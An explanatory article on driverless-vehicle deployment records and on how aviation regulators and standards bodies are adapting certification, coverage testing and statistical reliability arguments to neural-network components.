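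Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, then taken corrective action and gradually resumed them from late July. According to the department, its cars kept entering construction zones. California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Until then, the operational design domain of the largest American robotaxi service does not include freeways.

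Baidu's Apollo Go began a fully driverless commercial service in Wuhan in August 2022, and in August 2025 Baidu said that a car there earned enough to cover its direct operating costs. In late March 2026 many of the cars stopped abnormally, and Apollo Go suspended paid rides across the city. In November it was testing on the roads of one district to prepare for a phased return.

### Trucks and driver assistance

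Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. In 2026 Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, approved an electric truck with no cab, made by the Swedish company Einride. Its job is to carry goods from a warehouse of the supermarket chain Lidl to a shop in Edermünde, near Kassel (Kellerhoff 2026, *Autonom zur Filiale*). The route is about 400 metres long and the truck's top speed is 25 km/h, so a trip takes about a minute.

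Much of the safety of this one-minute trip comes from the restrictions on speed and route. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car that needed 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h would need about 3.5 metres from 25 km/h, although a loaded truck needs more. The engineers can also study every junction and driveway along the 400 metres of road.

In the spring of 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in the seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Announcements of driverless launches can therefore go out of date quickly.

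Miles driven with driver assistance should be counted separately from driverless miles, however sophisticated the software. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving could steer, brake and choose its path, but the driver had to watch the road and intervene when necessary. If a supervised car drives a mile without crashing, the software may have driven well or the driver may have corrected it. Combining the two counts would credit the software for crashes that drivers prevented.

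### Aircraft

Much of flying is automated, but very little of that automation uses learned components. Autopilots hold an airliner's altitude and course and can land it in fog, using control laws that engineers wrote and can analyse.

Luettig and colleagues reported in November 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, not even in their entertainment systems. Their review is two years old, so one may have been approved since then. The first to be approved is most likely to have a modest function, because in the guidance they describe, the European regulator was starting with lower levels of autonomy and the industry's draft standard with less critical functions.

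In aviation, research is much further along than products. Of the 70 papers that Luettig and colleagues analysed, 39% concerned flight management and operation, including taxiing and landing, and 34% concerned predicting which parts will need maintenance. A failure would count as "hazardous" in only three of the applications. Many of the most critical applications use computer vision, for tasks such as finding a runway, and these are also among the most complex. Simple functions where a failure does little harm are the safest places to start, but certifying them costs money and an airline may gain little from them.

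Learned agents have flown a full-size jet, the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force and its contractors modified to let experimental software control it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation began flying it in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and the aircraft could also leave the experimental mode by itself near preset limits. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, said the pilots never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

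The flights showed that a learned agent can control a fast jet in a demanding task. All 21 took place between December 2022 and September 2023 in military test airspace, with expert pilots ready to take over. That is far too few flights to estimate how often such an agent would fail in airline service.

### Why cars went first

Flying and driving are held to very different standards of reliability. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. No comparable number governs robotaxis, which people tend to judge against human drivers. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 2.8 million hours, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The aviation limit is several hundred times stricter, although the comparison is rough because the road figure covers deaths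 from every cause and the aviation limit applies to each type of failure separately.

Aviation classifies failures by their effect on safety, even for simple equipment. Luettig and colleagues studied a network that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computers, using lights as the test case. Failing to detect the cabin lights has no effect on safety, but failing to detect all the emergency lights is hazardous. Mistaking another device for a light and powering it wrongly could start a fire, which counts as catastrophic. A carmaker could put a much more capable network in a car without having to reach the same failure rate.

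A robotaxi can also often brake gently and wait for help when its software's confidence in its decisions drops, while an airliner over an ocean may be three hours from a runway and needs working controls until it lands. A car stopped on a quiet street is a nuisance, but one stopped in the middle lane of a freeway is a serious hazard, and a city full of stopped cars can block ambulances.

Cars and aircraft are also regulated differently. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the design before sale. The aviation authority must approve an aircraft's design first. Carmakers could therefore put unfinished software on the road with a person at the wheel and learn from millions of hours of driving. States can require permits for driverless operation, but California used that power against Waymo only after Waymo's cars had entered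 construction zones.

Driverless vehicles can get approval in advance, as the German truck did. Requiring such approval seems to favour vehicles that operate in narrow conditions, since a regulator can examine a 400-metre route much more thoroughly than all of Los Angeles.

### What a driverless mile measures

The deployment figures are strong evidence of use. Robotaxis controlled the car from the start, first with a safety driver and then without one, whereas Google's cooling system at first only recommended actions. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers without a safety driver every day. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, so the mileage somewhat overstates how much travel robotaxis provide. Those miles still count as exposure to risk, because an empty car can hit someone.

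The same figures are much weaker evidence of safety. A mileage total doesn't show what happened during those miles, and Waymo's software changed over the years it took to accumulate them. Almost 90% of the miles come from Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, where it hardly ever snows. Miles driven in Phoenix are a poor guide to how Waymo's cars will handle an icy junction in Denver, where the company opened in September 2026.

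Baidu said Apollo Go had kept an "excellent" safety record in results released after months of disruption in Wuhan. Waymo publishes crash rates well below those of human drivers but acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

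## Why do existing software standards not fit a trained network, and what is aviation putting in their place?

Airliners contain almost no learned software, partly because the rules for approving aircraft software assume that people wrote it. The main standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their requirements.

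### How DO-178C builds confidence

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst effect determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), which is aviation's version of an integrity level. Higher levels require more checks, including tests that exercise the code more thoroughly.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
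|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly heavier workload, inconvenience | No target for the code |
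| E | No effect on safety | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The engineers then refine the requirements step by step. For example, a system requirement might be to warn the pilots when the aircraft drifts 20 metres from the runway's centreline during an approach. A software requirement then covers how to calculate that distance, and a more detailed one gives the formula, units and precision. A programmer turns the detailed requirement into code. The engineers must be able to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that they can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

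The tests come from the requirements. While they run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, a measure known as structural coverage. Let x be the aircraft's position in metres, positive to the right of the centreline and negative to the left. The code for the distance might be:

if x ≥ 0, distance = x; otherwise, distance = −x

If the engineers test only x = 10, the tool reports that the second half of the code never ran. They may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or that half may serve no purpose. Here they forgot to test the left side.

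At level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "warn if the distance exceeds 20 metres and the aircraft is below 300 metres", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the distance condition false, and one with only the altitude condition false.

All of this gives confidence that a team wrote down what the software should do, built that and little else, and looked systematically for gaps, but it does not produce a failure rate.

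### Full coverage from one test

A very small neural network can calculate the same distance. It has two neurons, each of which multiplies x by a weight (1 for the first, −1 for the second) and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by another weight and adds the results:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), distance = 1 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

Apart from its loops, the only decision in the code that runs this network is whether a neuron's result is negative. When x = 10, the first neuron's result is 10 and the second's is −10, so a single test exercises both outcomes. The output of 10 is correct, and the test achieves 100% coverage even by the level A rule.

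If the last weight is changed from 1 to 0, the code stays the same and the test still gives 10 with full coverage. But at x = −10 the output is now 0, so an aircraft 10 metres to the left appears to be exactly on the centreline. The coverage tool showed that a test was missing for the hand-written code, but it shows no gap for the network.

Larger networks have the same problem, because they mostly repeat the same few operations more often. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100% coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, aerospace companies that would like to sell airborne machine-learning systems.

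### Where the trace breaks

Engineers could fix the small network by testing more values of x, because the requirement gives the correct distance for each one. The requirement "Detect the runway" does not give the correct answer for every image, and neither did any document for the pedestrian network. However much engineers refine this requirement, it will not become a rule that a programmer could write.

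The training data therefore stand in for the detailed requirements. In a 2024 NASA report, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues find that for functions such as perception, engineers cannot readily trace the general requirement to the data the way they trace ordinary requirements to each other.

The trace also breaks inside the network, because a single weight affects the output for many images and no weight corresponds to "runway edge" or "painted number". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing aviation's new standard, attributes the difference to who does the design. People design ordinary software for other people to read, while a machine produces the detailed design of a network.

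This removes the protection against functions that nobody asked for. If every runway in the training images has approach lights, a network may learn to identify runways by the lights. It would then score well until it was tested on a runway without them. A reviewer would find this kind of function in hand-written code as a line about lights with no requirement behind it, but the network has no such line.

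The gap is smaller for some networks. Collins has developed one that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an ordinary algorithm that needed a lot of computation. Its engineers can presumably run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any input, which would give them a complete specification even though the network's weights are unreadable.

### Learning assurance

Regulators and industry are drafting a replacement called learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA, which defines it as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances.

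EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. Their first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second, which ended in May 2021 and used a system for spotting other aircraft. Together, the projects examined every step of what EASA and Daedalean call the W-shaped process.

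The name comes from the V diagram that engineers usually use for software development, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The diagram for a learned component has two Vs, forming a W. The first V covers data and training and ends with a verified model, and the second covers converting that model to run on flight hardware and ends with a verified part of the aircraft.

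Suppose the landing system contains a network that must mark the four corners of the runway in a camera image during the last 5 km of an approach. The table lists the main steps for this network.

| Step | Evidence | Example of an error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational domain | Conditions and their limits, linked to requirements | Nobody considered wet runways |
| Set requirements for the data | Number, range and quality of images needed | The plan includes no approaches into low sun |
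| Collect and check the data | Checks on labels, sources and the separation of data sets | Someone labelled a taxiway as a runway |
| Train the model | Record of design choices, settings and software versions | Nobody can tell which data produced the model |
| Verify the model | Accuracy and robustness on unseen images | The model has memorised the training airports |
| Convert it for flight hardware | List of changes and an analysis of their effects | Rounding moves the corners |
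| Verify it again | The same tests on the flight computer, plus time and memory use | The answer arrives too late |

### Requirements and data

The operational domain for the runway network might have eight parameters, including distance, visibility, the height of the sun and the state of the runway surface. Agogino and colleagues propose checking that every requirement on the component refers to at least one parameter, and that every parameter appears in at least one requirement. If "wet surface" is on the list and no requirement covers it, someone has to decide whether the network must work when the runway is wet.

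They also sort possible inputs into categories. Most are ordinary. Edge and corner cases have parameters at the limits of the domain, such as the lowest permitted sun angle combined with the worst permitted visibility. Outliers are inputs outside the domain. If the description of the domain wrongly includes or excludes an input, the engineers have to correct it.

The domain then determines what data the engineers need. If each of the eight parameters has five ranges, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Ten images of each would add up to almost four million, and some combinations may hardly ever occur on a real approach. Engineers can fill some gaps with images from a simulator, but then they need evidence that the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough.

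Agogino and colleagues list several properties that the data should have, two of which conflict. A representative data set contains each kind of scene as often as it occurs in operation, while a balanced one contains similar numbers of each class. Suppose the network must also detect whether a vehicle is blocking the runway, which happens on one approach in 10,000. A network trained on representative data could be right 99.99% of the time by always outputting "clear". The engineers would therefore include blocked runways far more often than they occur. This makes the data set statistically biased, but Agogino and colleagues consider that kind of bias desirable.

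A less obvious weakness of completeness is that engineers measure it only against the parameters they have listed. A data set can cover all 390,625 combinations and still contain no closed runway with a large painted X, because nobody made "closed" a parameter. Agogino and colleagues recommend exploring the domain systematically, much as safety engineers search for hazards. This should reduce such omissions, but no calculation can confirm that the list is complete.

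A possible successor to structural coverage, called FLIP, applies to requirements written in formal logic. For the requirement "if the runway is in view and visibility exceeds 5 km, output the corners", FLIP generates an obligation for each condition to show how that condition contributes to meeting the requirement. The data set has full coverage when every obligation has at least one example that satisfies it. This resembles the level A rule for code, but it measures how well the data covers the requirement, so running the network is not enough to reach 100%. However, someone must first write the requirement in logic, and the logic still doesn't define "runway".

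When the images arrive, people check that each region labelled as a runway contains one. They also divide the images into three sets, for training the model, tuning it and testing it at the end. Neighbouring frames from one approach are nearly identical, so splitting the frames at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Splitting them by flight or by airport avoids this. Agogino and colleagues want evidence that the training process never had access to the test data.

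### Training and the first verification

Before training starts, the engineers choose the type of network, the measure of error that training will reduce and the rule for when to stop. The measure of error can cause trouble even when applied correctly. For example, in an image 2,000 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 16 pixels from 5 km away. An error of two pixels at that distance corresponds to about 6 metres on the ground, but at 500 metres it corresponds to about 60 centimetres. The two errors count equally in a measure based only on pixels, although one is ten times larger on the ground. Agogino and colleagues say more generally that performance measures for learned models do not readily relate to safety objectives.

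Although engineers cannot trace a network's individual weights to requirements, they can trace the finished model to the exact data, settings and software that produced it. If the network later misplaces a runway in snow, they can check whether its training images included snow and how people labelled them. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers need to qualify the training software only if they rely on it as evidence that the model is sound. The preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

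The first verification measures how well the model generalises. The quantity of interest is the generalisation gap:

gap = error in use − error on the training data

Engineers can't know the network's error in use in advance, so they estimate it from the test set. If the network misplaces a corner in 0.5% of training images and 2% of test images, the estimated gap between training error and error in use is 1.5 percentage points. If the engineers had set a limit of 1 point, they would have to revisit the data or the training. EASA's guidance also calls for a numerical bound on the gap, which requires statistical arguments about how much engineers can infer from a test set.

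A test set becomes less reliable the more engineers use it to choose between models. If they try 50 models on it and keep the best, the winner's score is partly luck. Cima and colleagues say that developers must control such comparisons carefully to avoid invalidating their guarantees. They also correct the wording of the first report, which seemed to place the repeated cycle of training and adjustment in the verification step. That cycle belongs in the training step, where nobody uses the test data.

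Agogino and colleagues found several competing definitions of robustness. They chose to call a model robust if its intended behaviour continues when the input varies within stated limits. For the runway network, engineers might darken each image slightly and check that no predicted corner moves by more than a pixel. If the range of changes to an image is small enough, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that the limit holds across the whole range instead of testing samples.

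There is a little public evidence from a real runway system. Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance* reports that Daedalean's system spotted a runway that was not in its training set from almost 5 km away. The test set should measure this kind of generalisation, but one runway is too few to estimate the failure rate. The project aimed to find out whether the W-shaped process could also satisfy the intent of the FAA's rules.

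### Conversion to flight hardware and the second verification

The computers used for training are too large and use too much power for most aircraft, and their software was not developed to aviation standards. Engineers therefore convert the model. They may remove connections that contribute little, replace variables with fixed values and store each weight with fewer digits. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, those values are about 0.008 apart and rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. These small changes do not always cancel out when the network adds up millions of products.

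Engineers must document each change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. They then repeat the accuracy and robustness tests on the flight version and measure its speed and memory use. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers have to test the software and hardware together, because separate checks cannot show that the flight version matches the trained model. If the processor later changes, engineers must analyse the effects again and repeat whichever checks the change affects.

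DO-178C still applies to the code that multiplies the weights and adds the results, because that code is ordinary software and engineers can verify that it does the arithmetic correctly. Learning assurance covers whether the weights are the right ones.

Two checks remain. People who were not involved in the development confirm that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements. The engineers then test the complete landing system against its original requirements, as they would for any other aircraft system.

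Agogino and colleagues group the evidence from all these steps into six kinds, which cover the operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. Their list applies only to feedforward networks (in which information flows in one direction) that were trained offline on labelled examples and then frozen. It includes the kinds of evidence that regulators are likely to need at a minimum, but not how much of each would be enough for a given level of criticality, which is probably the harder question. An engineer can follow every step and still not know whether the network needs 10,000 test images or a million.

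### What Europe has proposed

On November 10, 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA, the rules respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will connect these specifications to existing rules for areas such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

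EASA had planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that it was still to come. The comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses. Until the rules are final, EASA can apply its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which it says it is already doing.

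EASA classifies AI by how it works with its users. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. It includes supervised learning, which uses examples labeled by people, and unsupervised learning, which does not, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The proposal does not allow a safety-related system to keep learning in operation. To update a model, developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

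EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, the agency released a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). However, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 systems before 2035, and no systems whose decisions people cannot override until about 2050.

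The rules also depend on how an organisation uses a tool. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators that a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An engineer who uses the runway network to sort old flight recordings and checks every result could therefore avoid most of the W-shaped process.

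### The industry standard

Regulations set objectives, and companies usually meet them by following a technical standard. The standard for learned components is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to study the problem. The committee drew on earlier work in other industries, including AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case around a learned component.

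The first edition will cover only supervised learning with frozen models, at DAL C or below. Developers still have to carry out the usual safety assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level above C. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately.

That limit excludes many of the uses people imagine for AI in the cockpit. If an autopilot followed the runway network down to the ground, a wrong output could destroy the aircraft, which would normally put the function at level A. The same network might qualify if it only gave pilots an extra check on instruments they already trust. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA set the same limit for the first applications it would accept. It does not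 lower a network's level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The standard, ED-324, is late. A ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, along with a report on the gaps that the standard leaves for reinforcement learning. EASA had worried that the standard might not arrive in time to support EASA's rules.

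### The American approach

The FAA starts with individual products. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing processes wherever they work and begins with low-risk functions. At first it will consider only frozen models. When a product raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show compliance and record the agreement in an issue paper.

Collins used this route for its altitude network. It chose a function at DAL D, because the network only makes a recommendation and a pilot decides what to do. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and methods, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out an acceptable way to certify the network. This is a precedent for an easy case, because a bad recommendation has minor consequences and the old algorithm supplies the specification that runway detection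 lacks.

Manufacturers want the two regulators to agree, since they would otherwise have to certify the same component twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. Their employers would pay that cost, which gives them an interest in making this argument, but aircraft cross borders and their manufacturers need approval on both sides of the Atlantic.

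### Does a careful process produce a good network?

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it emphasises how developers build a model over how the deployed model behaves. A team could keep perfect records of its data, labels and training, and still end up with a network that misses runways in haze. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model itself and to show that the deployed system meets them:

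- how closely its output matches the expected output
- its behaviour inside and outside the operational domain
- its expected error when making predictions
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

DO-178C is open to a similar complaint, since it doesn't produce a failure rate either. But reviewers of ordinary code can read the line that calculates a distance and see that it is right. They can't check a network's weights this way, so the assurance argument has to rely more on the network's measured behaviour.

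The committee replied, in its presentation to the FAA, that its approach is based on performance, because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The W-shaped process does measure behaviour before and after the conversion to flight hardware. It also includes close counterparts to several of the FAA's characteristics. For example, its robustness requirement covers sensitivity to small changes, and both sides want evidence that the data are complete. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mostly about which evidence should count for more.

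The committee's reply does not specify which measure of performance to use. Suppose one runway network is wrong by 1.2 pixels in every image, and another is wrong by 1 pixel in 999 images and by 200 pixels in the thousandth. Both have an average error of 1.2 pixels, so both would meet a requirement on the average alone. But from 5 km away, the second network's 200-pixel error would place a corner of the runway nearly 600 metres from its true position. Software that compares successive frames might reject such a result, so Cima and colleagues study the network together with the tracking software around it.

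EASA managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to show that data are representative and that models generalise and are robust. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov, whose employer Collins has a network to certify, expects mathematical proof to play a large role in meeting the new objectives. Neither MLEAP's methods nor proof can show that the engineers described the operational domain correctly, so records of how they chose it are still necessary.

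### Can pilots rely on a system that nobody can read?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has raised a more basic objection. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and opposes giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical situations. It also warns that a system near the limits of its operational domain may stop answering, or invent an answer without telling the crew.

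EASA replies that its framework requires explainability, limits how critical the first AI systems can be and bans learning in operation. The framework distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for pilots. Engineers and investigators need to find out why a model produced an output, and they can use tools such as heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output most. If the heatmap for the runway network highlights the approach lights and not the runway, the network probably has a flaw. Pilots need something they can use in seconds, such as a warning that visibility is below the network's limit.

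This answers only part of the objection. EASA defines explainability as providing understandable information about how a system produces its results, at a level of detail suited to the user. It does not require that anyone can follow the calculation from pixels to corners. Where full insight is impossible, EASA expects additional safety measures. That would not satisfy the association's demand if read literally, and a large network would probably have to stay out of safety-critical functions.

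An engineer can read the code of a conventional autopilot, even though a pilot cannot, and can explain after an accident which line was wrong. For a network, investigators may be able to show only that it performs badly on a certain kind of image. That may be enough to correct the fault, but it gives less assurance that no similar fault remains.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA notes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards AI that works from explicit knowledge, which avoids the problem. Others keep the pilot in charge. One finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026 was a cockpit system that helps crews compare their options, and its maker, Kairós, says the pilot still makes the decisions. That meets the association's demand in form, although EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

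## Can testing and operating experience show that the failure rate is low enough?

Engineers who cannot interpret a network's weights can still run the network and count its failures. This works well for much ordinary equipment. For example, a manufacturer can estimate how often a relay sticks by switching a thousand relays on and off until enough have stuck. Whether counting failures works for a learned component depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

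### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect record, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would have produced such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. The same rule works for hours or miles. Rearranging it gives the amount of failure-free operation each target requires.

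| Target | Highest rate allowed per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Safety integrity level 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| Safety integrity level 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Safety integrity level 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

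The test hours can be divided among many units. A hundred machines could accumulate the hours needed for level 1 in about four months, so testing can realistically support a modest claim. But 10,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a century to accumulate 3 billion hours, and they would be carrying passengers while relying on an unproven component the whole time.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applies the rule to cars. Americans die on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and to show that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the human death rate were 1.2, 250 million miles would be enough, because a higher rate is easier to match.

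Even 275 million miles would show only that the cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. The upper bound rises to 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a single death would increase the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

### What a test set can establish

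A test set allows some errors and is much cheaper than a fleet. For the runway network, the engineers want to know how far its error rate on the test images could be from its true error rate. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 2% of the test images wrong could therefore have a true error rate of 3.2%. A million images would reduce the margin to 0.12 points, because making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images. A margin of one in a billion would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ images.

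The formula is loose when errors are rare, because it has to hold for any error rate. If the network got all 10,000 images right, the zero-failure rule would put its error rate below 0.03%, a bound 40 times tighter than the formula's. That is still far too high for aviation. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour, so a perfect test score is compatible with about 11 errors an hour. Tracking software might reject most of them, but how many it rejects depends on whether they come singly or in runs, which the test score does not show.

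### When the arithmetic is valid

Trials are independent when the result of one gives no information about the next. Images in a test set often aren't independent. If the 10,000 images come from 50 approaches, with 200 nearly identical frames from each, the test may contain little more information than 50 trials. The bound after a perfect score would then be about 6%, not 0.03%.

The test sample must also represent the cases the system will meet in use. The National Academies warn that training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the error rate rises wherever the rare cases become more common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital that treats mostly veterans. Even a test set drawn at random from the first hospital would give the wrong error rate for the second.

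Someone also has to recognise each failure. If both the network and the person labelling the images miss a pedestrian, the test records a success. The count n also applies to only one version of the network. Strictly, each retraining resets it to zero, although few developers would discard all their earlier evidence after a small change.

### Can anything replace the missing hours?

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not demonstrate failure rates near 10⁻⁹, and both anticipated the obvious ways round the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered one of these, which is to fix each fault that testing reveals, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the curve. They objected that this would extrapolate far beyond any data. Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software gives a reason to distrust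 such extrapolation. About a third of the faults he studied each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, so removing one made almost no difference to the failure rate.

Redundancy does not shorten the testing. Two programs that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would fail together in only one hour out of 10 billion if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can assume this. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Measuring how often two programs fail together takes as long as testing the pair as a single system. Two networks trained on the same images are, if anything, more likely than those programs to make the same mistakes.

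Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* used a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Someone with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give roughly even odds that it will run for another 1,000. An observer who believes after those 1,000 hours that it will run for a billion must have been almost as confident beforehand. Good development practice and experience with similar products can supply some of that confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this was far from enough.

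Neither paper shows that software cannot be this reliable, and aircraft software has an excellent record. But developers of aircraft software can review the code as well as test it, while developers of a neural network depend more on the kind of testing that both papers found inadequate.

### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers usually have some confidence in a system before it enters service, but few could justify a complete probability distribution for its failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. The calculation then covers every distribution consistent with that belief and uses the least favourable result.

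Let b be the target rate, ε a lower rate, and θ the assessor's prior confidence that the true rate is no higher than ε. In the least favourable case, the true rate is either exactly ε or just above b. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the target is met is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

In this example, the target is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car is ten times safer than a human driver needs 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million.

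The result therefore depends mostly on the prior confidence. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the miles, and for a learned component it is hard to see what would justify 90%. The records of data and training that aviation's draft standard requires do not translate into a failure rate. In aviation, even strong prior confidence helps too little. An assessor with 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

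A single failure can also invalidate the argument. If the assessor's belief allows for a car that never kills anyone, the least favourable curve assigns the whole 90% to that possibility, and the first death rules it out. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who adapted the method to autonomous vehicles in 2020, therefore also ask the assessor to state a limit on how safe the car could be.

### Simulation and rare events

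A developer can run billions of simulated miles on each new version of the software. Simulation also allows tests that would be unethical on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

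That is good evidence that the software avoids some deadly human mistakes. But people had caused all the crashes in the set, so it contained none that only a robotaxi would cause. Extra simulated miles give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but they don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the street, which the National Academies call sim-to-real shift. A developer who claims a rate of 10⁻⁹ from simulation needs to know that the simulated and real failure rates differ by less than that, and only real driving can show it. UN rules on automated driving therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible.

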